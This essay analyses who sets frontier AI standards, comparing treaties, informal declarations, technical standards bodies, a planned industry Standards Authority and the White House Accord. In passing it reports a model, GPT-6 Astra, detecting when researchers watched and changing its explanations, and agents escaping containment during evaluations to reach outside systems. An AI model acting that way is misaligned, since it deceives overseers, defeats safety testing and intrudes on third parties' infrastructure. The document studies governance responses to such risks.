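# Who writes frontier AI standards: binding treaties, informal agreements and industry bodies

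## What a frontier AI standard is, and who writes them now

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and those close behind them. A handful of companies, mostly in the United States and China, build these systems. A frontier AI standard sets out how to do or measure something in that work. It might specify how capable a model may become before its developer needs to add safeguards, which tests count, or how securely to store the model's weights (the learned numbers a thief would need to run it). Some standards have the force of law, but many don't, and people in the field use the same word for both.

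Diplomats, legislators, engineers and AI developers were all writing frontier AI standards in late 2026. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* described an emerging layered arrangement in which the United Nations offers a place to coordinate, technical bodies turn principles into requirements, national governments write and enforce duties, and independent evaluators check the results. The article acknowledged that nobody had settled how to divide the work, who could enforce the rules, or which countries had a say.

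### The choices inside a single rule

A rule might require outsiders to test any model able to assist serious cyberattacks before it is released. Versions of this rule have already been proposed. In September 2026 twenty-two leaders signed A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which asks for mandatory testing before deployment and for independent evaluation. On 10 November the Australian government announced that it would legislate along similar lines, and *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Piper Alderman, lists independent evaluation among the proposed duties. Anyone who had to apply the rule as worded would struggle to interpret nearly every phrase.

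A rule for models "able to assist serious cyberattacks" needs a threshold. A drafter could choose a compute threshold, which applies the rule above a set amount of training computation. Developers can estimate that amount in advance, but it is a rough proxy for hacking skill. A capability threshold, which applies the rule when a model shows a measured ability, is more closely tied to the risk but harder to measure. OpenAI already rates its models against two cybersecurity levels of its own, High and Critical. A rule that began at High would cover more models, and cover them sooner, than one that began at Critical. Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University, whose November paper Biometric Update summarises, would impose extra duties only where there is both serious cyber capability and foreseeable exposure. The Australian announcement describes frontier AI as "the most sophisticated models at the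 cutting edge of current technological capability" and gives no threshold.

Evaluators can test the bare model or the product with its filters and access limits switched on. Fusco favours rating the model as its developer will deploy it, and rating it again after updates or safeguard failures. That seems reasonable for a model that stays on the developer's servers. It is less convincing for one whose weights are public, since users can strip the safeguards and nobody can recall the weights. A pass is also weaker evidence if the model can detect that it is being tested. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that OpenAI found in one study that its September model, GPT-6 Astra, began to detect when researchers were watching and changed its explanations accordingly.

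"Outsiders" might mean a government institute, a commercial auditor or a university group, and the word doesn't specify how much access they get. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed giving evaluators access like an employee's, which is much more than being able to type questions into a finished product. The United States has a government tester, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that people in the industry doubt it has the expertise or money for the job. The article also reports that the three companies were considering whether their own planned standards body should assess models itself. If it did, the tested companies would have founded the "outsider", and whether that satisfies the rule would depend on how the drafter defines the word.

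The consequence of failing a test is just as undecided. A failed test could block the release, oblige the developer to add safeguards, limit the model to approved users, or only lead to a confidential notice to a regulator. Each option has its own practical requirements. Limiting a model to approved users, for example, depends on somebody being able to check who the users are. In June 2026 a US government directive required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days.

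Requiring tests "before release" is also a drafter's choice, and perhaps the easiest to overlook. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own through software tools) escaped containment during an evaluation and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic separately reported that AI systems under evaluation had reached third parties' systems after a configuration error gave them internet access. Both incidents happened before the systems had customers, so a duty to test before release would not have stopped either one unless the drafter had tied it to an earlier moment, such as when an agent first gets network access.

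Two drafters could therefore start from the same sentence and write rules that have little in common. One sets the threshold at Critical, tests the product with its filters on, accepts an auditor paid by the developer, and asks for a report. The other sets it at High, tests the bare model, sends in government staff with employee-like access, and blocks release if the model fails. A legislature that passes the sentence and lets someone else fill in these details still decides that a duty exists and who owes it, but it leaves much of the rule's content to them.

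Companies can also gain commercially from how a standard's blanks are filled in. Broad testing requirements before release would weigh most on smaller developers, as Biometric Update notes. Max von Thun, director of Open Markets Institute Europe, told Tom's Hardware that he thinks many of the safety concerns are sincerely held, but that the large American developers are vulnerable to cheaper rivals. A company can be both sincere about safety and vulnerable to cheaper rivals, so its sincerity doesn't settle whether it should choose the threshold.

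### Treaties, informal agreements, technical standards and self-regulation

A treaty is a written agreement between states that is binding under international law, but only on the states that join it. A framework convention generally sets principles and institutions first and leaves detailed duties to later protocols or annexes. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of European states, opened a treaty of this kind, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, for signature in September 2024. Singapore proposed a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards two years later.

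An informal agreement is a text that states, officials or companies adopt without intending to bind themselves legally. Examples include the Call for Control and the Dumfries House Principles of 4 December 2026, which grew out of a meeting of AI leaders that King Charles III convened in Scotland. According to IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026), the Principles are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system. Lawyers often call informal agreements soft law, which Pasqua's *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance* defines as norms, principles and guidelines that are meant to influence behaviour but lack direct legal enforcement.

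A technical standard is a specification drafted and voted on by a body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) or the UN's International Telecommunication Union (ITU). ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI systems. ITU's security group has increased its work items on AI agents from eight to 25 in a year. Engineers can use such specifications to define how an agent proves its identity and what records it must leave, but not to decide who has to comply or what penalty follows a failure.

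Under self-regulation, an industry writes rules for its members and polices them, with or without a public supervisor. Private standard-setting is common, and Hovenkamp (2026), in *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity*, gives building codes and construction materials as examples. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the largest AI companies were working on their own standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The body is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and is modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for US brokerage firms. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hope to launch it at the end of 2026 or in early 2027, without government oversight. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards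 Authority for Frontier AI*, it would set standards for testing before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors, but its enforcement powers remain unstated. A single company's safety framework is a weaker form of self-regulation because nobody outside the company polices it.

### Whether a text binds, and who drafted it

Arguments about "a treaty or an industry body" tend to confuse these two matters. *Introduction and Key Issues Surrounding Informal International Lawmaking* (Berman, Duquet, Pauwelyn, Wessel and Wouters, 2012) helps separate them by describing three ways in which international law-making can be informal. The output is informal when it is a guideline, standard or declaration rather than a treaty. The process is informal when it runs through a loosely organised network or forum rather than a treaty-based organisation, though such a forum may still have permanent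 staff and detailed procedures. The actors are informal when regulators, agencies or specialist ministries do the work that heads of state and foreign ministries traditionally do.

An arrangement can be formal in one respect and informal in another. The Call for Control has an informal output, but presidents and prime ministers signed it. ITU is a treaty-based organisation with a formal process, but its specifications are not treaties. *The Exercise of Public Authority Through Informal International Lawmaking* (Pauwelyn, Wessel and Wouters, 2016) excludes cooperation that involves only private actors. The planned Standards Authority would therefore not be informal international law-making in the paper's sense if it goes ahead without governments.

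Political scientists have a different scale, which grades the text itself. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, use three dimensions:

- Obligation is the degree to which a rule legally binds the actors, so that others can judge their conduct under the procedures of law.
- Precision is the degree to which the rule defines unambiguously what it requires, permits or forbids.
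- Delegation is the degree to which third parties have authority to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules.

Hard law scores high on all three dimensions, or at least on obligation and delegation. Soft law is weak on one or more of them. Each dimension can vary independently. Technical standards, for example, are precise, but nobody has to follow them and no court applies them. The Dumfries House Principles are much less precise. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) quotes the line "Developers and deployers should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", and it is hard to imagine how anyone could show that a company had breached it. The Australian plan would be binding and enforced by a regulator, but it will remain imprecise until someone sets the thresholds.

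Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, who helped devise that scale, compared its two ends in a companion article. According to the summary in Dominic Ricottone's wiki, under *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, they argue that hard law makes promises more credible because a breach damages at least a state's reputation, and that it gives later agreements something to build on. But hard law is more difficult to negotiate, cuts further into states' sovereignty, and, when the facts are uncertain, commits them to terms they may regret. Soft law is easier to reach and easier to leave if new information arrives, but if one party can leave easily, the others can't rely on the agreement very far. Abbott and colleagues decline to call either end superior. They also exclude compliance from their definition, so a high score on the scale is not evidence that anyone behaves differently.

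They also observe that a non-binding declaration could have exactly the same content as a treaty, which matters for the cyberattack rule. A binding text, in turn, can take its content from almost anyone. States can conclude a treaty and leave the technical drafting to experts. When Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN convention, he pointed to the ITU for technical standards and to the International Atomic Energy Agency as the example for verification. Legislatures can also make voluntary material compulsory. Pasqua traces the EU AI Act's requirements on transparency and accountability to ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote in 2019.

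California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, which looks like public regulation. But the companies decide what the frameworks say, which makes the arrangement look a good deal like self-regulation too.

### The main texts and bodies in December 2026

The United States has both voluntary and binding AI standards. According to Tam, in *United States*, federal policy rests largely on voluntary arrangements, including the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and several bills for mandatory audits or evaluations have yet to become law. States have passed binding statutes. Illinois will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028, and Connecticut has a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers.

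In the table, the power to change a text means the power to alter its wording. Where a text is only a plan, the entry gives its current status.

| Text or body | Author | Legal form | Who may change it | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI | States, through the Council of Europe | Treaty | Its parties, by agreed amendment | Pasqua |
| UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards | Singapore, as proposer | Proposed treaty | No agreed text yet | Biometric Update |
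| EU AI Act | EU legislature | Binding regulation | EU legislature | Pasqua |
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | State legislature | Statute, effective January 2026 | State legislature | Tam |
| New York's RAISE Act | State legislature | Statute, effective January 2027 | State legislature | Tam |
| Australian AI Standards | Australian government | Planned legislation | Undecided; companies would have to follow updates | Piper Alderman |
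| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | US administration and AI companies | Voluntary accord | Its signatories | Tam |
| A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Twenty-two leaders | Informal agreement | Its signatories | Biometric Update |
| OECD AI Principles | OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states | Informal agreement | OECD, which updated them in 2024 | Pasqua |
| Hiroshima Process code of conduct | G7 governments | Voluntary code | G7 governments | Pasqua |
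| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and IEC | Technical standard | ISO and IEC, through their voting procedures | Pasqua |
| ITU security specifications for AI agents | ITU study group | Technical standards in preparation | ITU, through its study group | Biometric Update |
| Dumfries House Principles | AI leaders, with the Ditchley Foundation as facilitator | Informal agreement | Its authors | IT-Online |
| OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds | OpenAI | Company policy | OpenAI alone | Biometric Update |
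| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Planned self-regulatory organisation | Undecided; the founders control the plan | Stan |

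## The case for a binding treaty

One argument for a binding treaty is that companies in two countries build most frontier models, but those models can do damage anywhere. Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, said he signed the Call for Control because the risks cross borders and effective safeguards therefore need international cooperation, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), which reviews the proposals made since 2023, also reports a common fear that states will neglect safety if each expects its rivals to press ahead.

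Another argument for a treaty is consent. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, in *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, described AI as an experiment on whole societies "without a plan and without consent". A treaty binds only the states that accept it, so its supporters expect the drafters to listen to countries that have no AI developers of their own.

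### Borders, races and consent

AI can clearly cause harm across borders, but that doesn't by itself show that a treaty is needed. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wants a switch that would let her government cut off an AI model in an emergency. According to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*, she would make the switch a condition of purchase. A buyer can set that condition without a treaty. But the switch would not help if an agent escaped from a test in California and broke into a bank in Bridgetown. For protection against that, Barbados depends on the rules in the developer's home country. Strict American and Chinese laws would protect it about as well as a treaty would, if those two governments chose to pass them.

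One argument for a binding treaty is that a country that pauses AI development alone could soon lose its lead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the US and China paused together, without enforcement elsewhere, it might take a couple of years for somebody else to catch up. The team works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit, and wants to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. These rough figures suggest that American and Chinese participation would provide most of the early delay. Other countries' participation would matter later, as more of them became able to build such systems.

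The argument also assumes that governments would most like everyone to stop. If Washington and Beijing both want this but would rather race than stop alone, both will race and regret it, and a treaty that lets each see the other stopping would help. A treaty has little to offer a government that would rather win than have everyone stop. Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt. They expect leaders to change their minds once they understand the danger, but they could easily be wrong.

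Barbados might find the consent step weaker than it sounds. A state without AI developers can refuse to sign, but its refusal changes nothing in the laboratories, and it gains bargaining power only if the other parties need its signature. A state can also have a seat at the table without a binding text. In *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Offers Platform to Build Safe Systems*, Guterres promised every country one when he launched the UN's AI dialogue, a forum for discussion, in 2025.

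### Three treaty designs

Most of the proposals count training computation in FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps a chip performs), but their thresholds vary widely. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) presented an early draft that drew on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. According to Scholefield and colleagues, that draft set its threshold at 10^21 FLOP, while the campaign group PauseAI proposed 10^25, ten thousand times as high. The EU AI Act also uses 10^25, but only to decide which models carry extra duties.

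Scher and colleagues drafted a complete agreement as an example for governments to negotiate over. It would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a limit that some models already in use exceed. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with public weights, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers would have to submit their code and data in advance and use only approved techniques. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no permission. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply to further training of existing models, many of which have public weights.

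An Executive Council would govern the agreement, and at first its only members would be the United States and China. It would act only by consensus, and either member could veto decisions by the technical body beneath it. The head of that body could change a threshold immediately if delay posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Inspectors from both countries would be present at the training site, and either side could refuse to let a mid-sized run begin. Other states could join the agreement, and the council could invite some of them to its debates, but they would have no vote there unless it admitted them as members. A, state such as Barbados could therefore be firmly bound by the treaty and have almost no say in it. States that stayed out would lose access to the AI chips that the agreement controls.

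The ban depends on knowing where the chips are. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move into a declared facility within 120 days. At full speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so a run of 10^22 FLOP would take them about a week and one of 10^24 about two years. Somebody who stayed below the cluster limit could therefore break the ban only very slowly.

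That protection would weaken over time, because better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given capability by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10^22 FLOP would match today's 10^24 in a little over four years, and an unmonitored cluster could complete it in a week. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into better algorithms, though they admit that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea.

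Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would let large training runs continue, subject to conditions. States would agree on a compute threshold, and a developer that crossed it would face audits of its models, information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable.

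Those decisions would rest on tests that aren't yet very good. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK institute's own warning that evaluations cannot currently act as a "certification" of safety. They also describe a disagreement about who has to prove what. Righetti, a researcher they cite, notes that a model which answers biology questions well may not be able to help a novice make a weapon. He wants tests convincing enough to justify a pause, such as a randomised trial with non-experts. Miotti and Wasil would make developers produce positive evidence of safety. While tests are this immature, the choice between these approaches could decide most cases. If the institutes had to prove danger, few runs would stop. Requiring developers to prove safety would stop most of them, and the conditional treaty would then work much like MIRI's ban.

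Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a system that borrows from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which limits the spread of nuclear weapons. National regulators would make and enforce the rules for companies. An International AI Agency would help to harmonise and monitor the national regulatory systems, and could eventually inspect data centres. A Secure Chips Agreement would stop states without a certified regulatory system from importing advanced chips. Belfield would start with the existing network of safety institutes and current export controls, and he expects the work to take years or decades.

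Belfield argues that AI may be easier to control at the source than nuclear technology. Between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the sensitive goods on the nuclear suppliers' control list, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. But a threat to withhold imports works best on countries that rely on them. It would give India or Brazil a strong reason to accept inspections, and it would put much less pressure on the United States, whose companies design the leading chips. China would also have less to lose as its own chips improved. Belfield's plan therefore depends on the main chip powers accepting the rules before it can spread them to other countries.

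### What governments asked for in 2026

Governments asked for much less than any of these designs. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of the Republic of Finland published on 21 September, asks companies for mandatory testing without specifying who would make it mandatory. It asks governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

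The 22 signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among them, and that the Call created no agency and specified no thresholds. By November, 32 states and the Commission had joined, according to the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, cited in HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

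On 23 November, at a summit in Bridgetown hosted by the UN and Barbados, Guterres asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risk. He set a deadline of "within the next year" and asked for "independent and credible oversight", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder* reports that the proposed framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models.

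Gill said before the summit that it would not produce a treaty. Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* reports that the organisers wanted principles and methods that states could adapt to their own systems. Berliner Zeitung describes the closing declaration as a political appeal, and found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. According to a figure from Bridgetown reported by Mediafax, high-income countries have about 500 teams for responding to AI incidents, and low-income countries have six. This matters for any future treaty because a right to inspect or test a model is of little use to a government without people to do the work.

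Britain has a plan of its own. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four "guardrails":

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
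- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Downing Street calls for "international agreement" on these points but does not specify a legal form. The G20 cannot make law and its leaders normally issue joint declarations, so a political text seems more likely than a treaty. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* dates the Manchester summit to 27–28 November 2027. Burnham thinks waiting until then would be too slow, according to *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the G20's earlier meeting in Miami.

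Burnham's decision not to sign the Call drew criticism at home. LBC's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* quotes the former minister Darren Jones, who thinks Burnham declined partly because of the institute's special access to American models. If he is right, a government with privileged access to the developers may be reluctant to risk it for a treaty.

President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control" for AI. He promised to encourage superintelligence and not rein it in, with the Justice Department watching closely. His position rules out anything like the MIRI draft for now, but leaves some room for narrower deals. The Straits Times reports that senior American and Chinese leaders had pledged further talks on AI safety on 20 September.

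China's position is less clear. It did not sign the Call at its launch, but in July 2025 it had proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai. Such an organisation could host treaty negotiations, but proposing it does not commit China to letting foreign inspectors into its data centres, which the MIRI draft would require.

### The Council of Europe's convention

States have already written one binding treaty on AI. A Council of Europe committee negotiated the Framework Convention between 2022 and 2024. The Independent's *UK signs first international treaty on artificial intelligence* reports that Britain, the EU and the United States signed it. The convention requires its parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law from the dangers of AI. It sets no compute or capability thresholds for frontier models.

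The convention also lets each party choose whether to apply the treaty's obligations directly to private companies or take "other appropriate measures" to deal with the risks they create. This flexibility probably made the treaty easier to sign, but two parties can both comply while requiring very different things of their developers.

Society for Computers & Law's *UK signs first international treaty addressing risks of AI* (2024) explains that the convention enters into force three months or slightly more after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. A frontier AI treaty with a similar rule would need separate rules for what developers may do in the meantime.

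### Too early, unverifiable or aimed at the wrong thing

A treaty might come too early and lock in the wrong rules. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody knows how much training computation produces a dangerous model, but they argue that this uncertainty favours a low limit now. More chips will spread while governments wait, and once a dangerous model exists, the authorities will have to control its use as well as its training, which requires more invasive measures.

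The point about chips is persuasive, but the numbers go out of date quickly. Scher and colleagues designed their ban for the algorithms of mid-2025. If the threefold yearly improvement has continued, a run of 10^24 FLOP in December 2026 achieves roughly what a run of 4 × 10^24 FLOP did in mid-2025, which is about the size of the DeepSeek-R1 run that the ban would have excluded.

Verification is a harder problem. Supporters point to arms control, where inspectors made hundreds of site visits in the first few years of START, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet nuclear arsenals. Frontier training also needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which are hard to hide. But an inspector who finds a chip still has to learn what it is computing. Scher and colleagues say that remote methods are at an early stage and that inspectors would need continuing physical access. They list leaks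 of sensitive information among the drawbacks. To monitor research, which needs no large building, they would rely on intelligence, interviews and whistleblowers. They think their precedents show that governments can carry out such measures, but don't guarantee that the measures would work for AI.

Even a verifiable treaty can end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) treats START as perhaps the closest precedent and notes that a party could withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. Russia later suspended its participation in the successor treaty, New START. Withdrawal would be an especially serious risk for an AI treaty that left the chips in place, since a country that withdrew could resume training quickly. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem. If the chips and their supply chain were dismantled, restarting might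 take a decade or more, but they chose not to propose this so that existing AI services could keep running.

Some critics think compute is the wrong target. Scholefield and colleagues report the objection that the link between computation and capability is an observed pattern and could weaken. Belfield says his own plan would be less compelling if algorithms improved sharply or developers could spread training across many sites. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. That is a good reason to use compute as the first trigger, but a compute trigger doesn't help with models that have already been trained, such as the agents that reached Hugging Face in July. A treaty meant to prevent that kind of incident would also need rules on how developers contain the systems they test.

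Such a treaty would also let governments track chips, monitor training and keep watch on researchers, and an authoritarian government could misuse these powers. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because between one and ten people might end up controlling an aligned superintelligence. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and multilateral controls as safeguards. Their comparison is most persuasive to readers who expect superintelligence soon. Readers who don't would be accepting surveillance now to guard against a danger they consider remote, and might reasonably prefer the audits that Scholefield and colleagues propose.

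## The case for standards written by the developers

A treaty could take years to negotiate, but a developer can change its own rules at any time. In November 2026 Anthropic began a trial of a rule that it must wait 14 days after training each new model before using it to research the capabilities of the next one. It also delayed the main training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to work on cybersecurity and alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend). La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that the company moved more than 100 employees from capabilities work to alignment and security.

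### Knowledge, access and speed

Supporters of developer-written standards point to developers' knowledge of their own systems. Developers train the models, hold the records and can test a system before anyone outside the company sees it. Large-scale testing also takes a lot of computing power and people whom governments struggle to hire. For this reason, Google DeepMind chief Demis Hassabis expects most of the money to come from industry, according to The Straits Times.

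Some supporters also distrust government regulators. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues that AI companies already have internal safety systems and need independent standard-setting and auditing, which he prefers to a regulator controlled by the White House. The June directive that led Anthropic to disable two models for 18 days gave developers a practical reason to agree. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* attributes the industry's support for a standards body partly to a desire to avoid another such chaotic shutdown.

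Dario Amodei thinks competition can spread good practice without a regulator. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" that works partly through recruitment. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of a safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates do, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is Amodei's account of his own company, and the mechanism can only work on practices that candidates know about. He also accepts that it works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

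Developers' knowledge is a good reason to involve them in drafting tests. Their access is a weaker reason, because outsiders lack access mainly where developers haven't given it and the law hasn't required it. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let embedded evaluators (outside testers who work inside the company) see what an employee sees. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the evaluators have received less than that, because the companies also want to protect their intellectual property.

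A company that can tighten a rule in a week can also loosen it that quickly, and Anthropic didn't need anyone's permission to rewrite its safety policy in February 2026. Knowing a system also doesn't guarantee control of it, as OpenAI found when its agents escaped from a test in July.

Governments are slow. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares them to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. But he wrote that essay in June to press for federal law. Readers can accept the comparison and conclude that legislators should start sooner, without concluding that companies should do the job for them.

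### How the Standards Authority lost its supervisor

Hassabis published the first version of the industry's plan on X in July 2026, after AI executives had pitched the idea to world leaders at the G7 summit in June. He proposed a standards body backed by the US government and funded by the developers. It would test models for cyber and biological dangers and for deceptive or uncontrolled behaviour. Independent technical experts would hold most of its board seats, alongside people from industry, government and the open-source community.

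As TechCentral describes the plan, developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The rule would cover foreign models and models with public weights, but exempt start-ups and academic systems. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the idea within a day, although Elon Musk of xAI only called it a good starting point.

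Anthropic, OpenAI and Google then began working on it together. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that their talks started before 12 September, when Amodei publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. The companies originally wanted federal oversight, but according to Stan, that plan stalled because too few people in the administration backed a draft executive order. By 24 September, the companies were planning to launch the Standards Authority without the government around the turn of the year.

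The Authority would set standards for tests, certify auditors, and set standards for reporting safety incidents. Its lack of stated enforcement powers matters most for incident reporting, because a reporting standard is only useful if companies have some reason to report embarrassing incidents, and a body without powers can't give them one.

Agreement beyond the founders also looks difficult. In October Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described to his staff three proposals the industry had discussed for pacing AI. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that OpenAI would struggle to get every frontier developer to agree on one of them. In early December the Authority was still a plan.

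The industry already has a safety organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. The Forum funds safety research, publishes guidance on how to evaluate models and manage their risks, and helps its members share information about threats and vulnerabilities. It doesn't license models or punish members. In July 2026 xAI was the only major frontier developer outside it. The proposed Authority would go further by setting standards that an outsider could use to pass or fail a company, so companies would have more to lose by joining.

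### The comparison with FINRA

The companies' chosen model, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), is a private body that the brokerage industry pays for, but it depends heavily on public law. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 requires most brokers who deal with the public to join a registered association, which in practice means FINRA. Section 15A of the Act requires such an association to have rules for disciplining members, with penalties from censure and fines to suspension and expulsion. A broker that FINRA punishes can appeal to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, and then to the courts.

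Under Section 19(b), FINRA files a proposed rule change with the SEC, which publishes it, invites comments and approves it only if it is consistent with the Act. Some changes, mainly to fees and administration, take effect on filing, but the SEC can suspend those within 60 days. The SEC can also amend FINRA's rules on its own initiative. It has 45 days from publication to act on an ordinary proposal and can extend that to 240 days in a contested case. This is slower than a company introducing a waiting period on its own authority, but much faster than most treaties.

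| Feature | FINRA | Hassabis's July proposal | Standards Authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for most brokers who deal with the public | Voluntary at first, then a test for access to the US market | No law requires it |
| Who approves the rules | The SEC, in most cases | US backing, with no stated approval procedure | No government oversight |
| Penalties | Censure, fines, suspension, expulsion | Exclusion from the US market once the test is compulsory | Not stated |
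| Appeal | To the SEC, then the courts | Not stated | Not stated |
| Board | Must represent members, and include someone who represents issuers and investors | Mostly independent experts | Not stated |

The Authority would be a private body like FINRA, but it would lack nearly everything that makes brokers obey FINRA. A broker that FINRA expels generally loses the right to deal with the public, but an AI company that left the Authority could release its next model immediately unless it had signed a contract that prevented it.

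Softer pressures might still work. Hassabis told Axios that being tested could become prestigious, since it would show that a developer's models count as frontier models. Large customers and insurers could also require a certificate. But these pressures are weakest on developers that give their models away, as several Chinese developers do. TechCentral notes that Hassabis doesn't explain how a body anchored in the US would get Chinese companies to submit models. Even compulsory testing could only keep those companies' models out of the American market, and that would be hard to enforce when anyone can download the weights.

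### The White House Accord

The government has a role in a second arrangement but has claimed no legal power under it. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes a four-point plan built around independent audits and "robust internal controls", and reads it as a decision to stay with self-regulation. "Morally binding" is accurate in that no regulator or court can enforce the accord.

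The signatories met officials from the administration's AI task force on 3 December and set some dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the White House's account:

| Date | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team and hired an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announced a process for internal controls, including controls that stop models from accessing systems in unexpected ways |
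| 31 January 2027 | Put in place minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aimed to have an independent committee of its board review compliance with the Accord |

The dates make the Accord easier to check, because an outsider can see whether a company has hired an auditor by December 31. But that deadline is a month before the one for the minimum standards the auditor is supposed to audit against. Unless a company finishes its standards early, its auditor will start work without them. Each company will also write its own standards, so six auditors could all report satisfactory results that nobody can compare.

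The Standards Authority might fill that gap, since it would write common tests and certify auditors, but it may not open until after the companies have hired their auditors. Meta, Nvidia and xAI also signed the Accord but did not help found the Authority, and they might not welcome standards that three of their competitors wrote.

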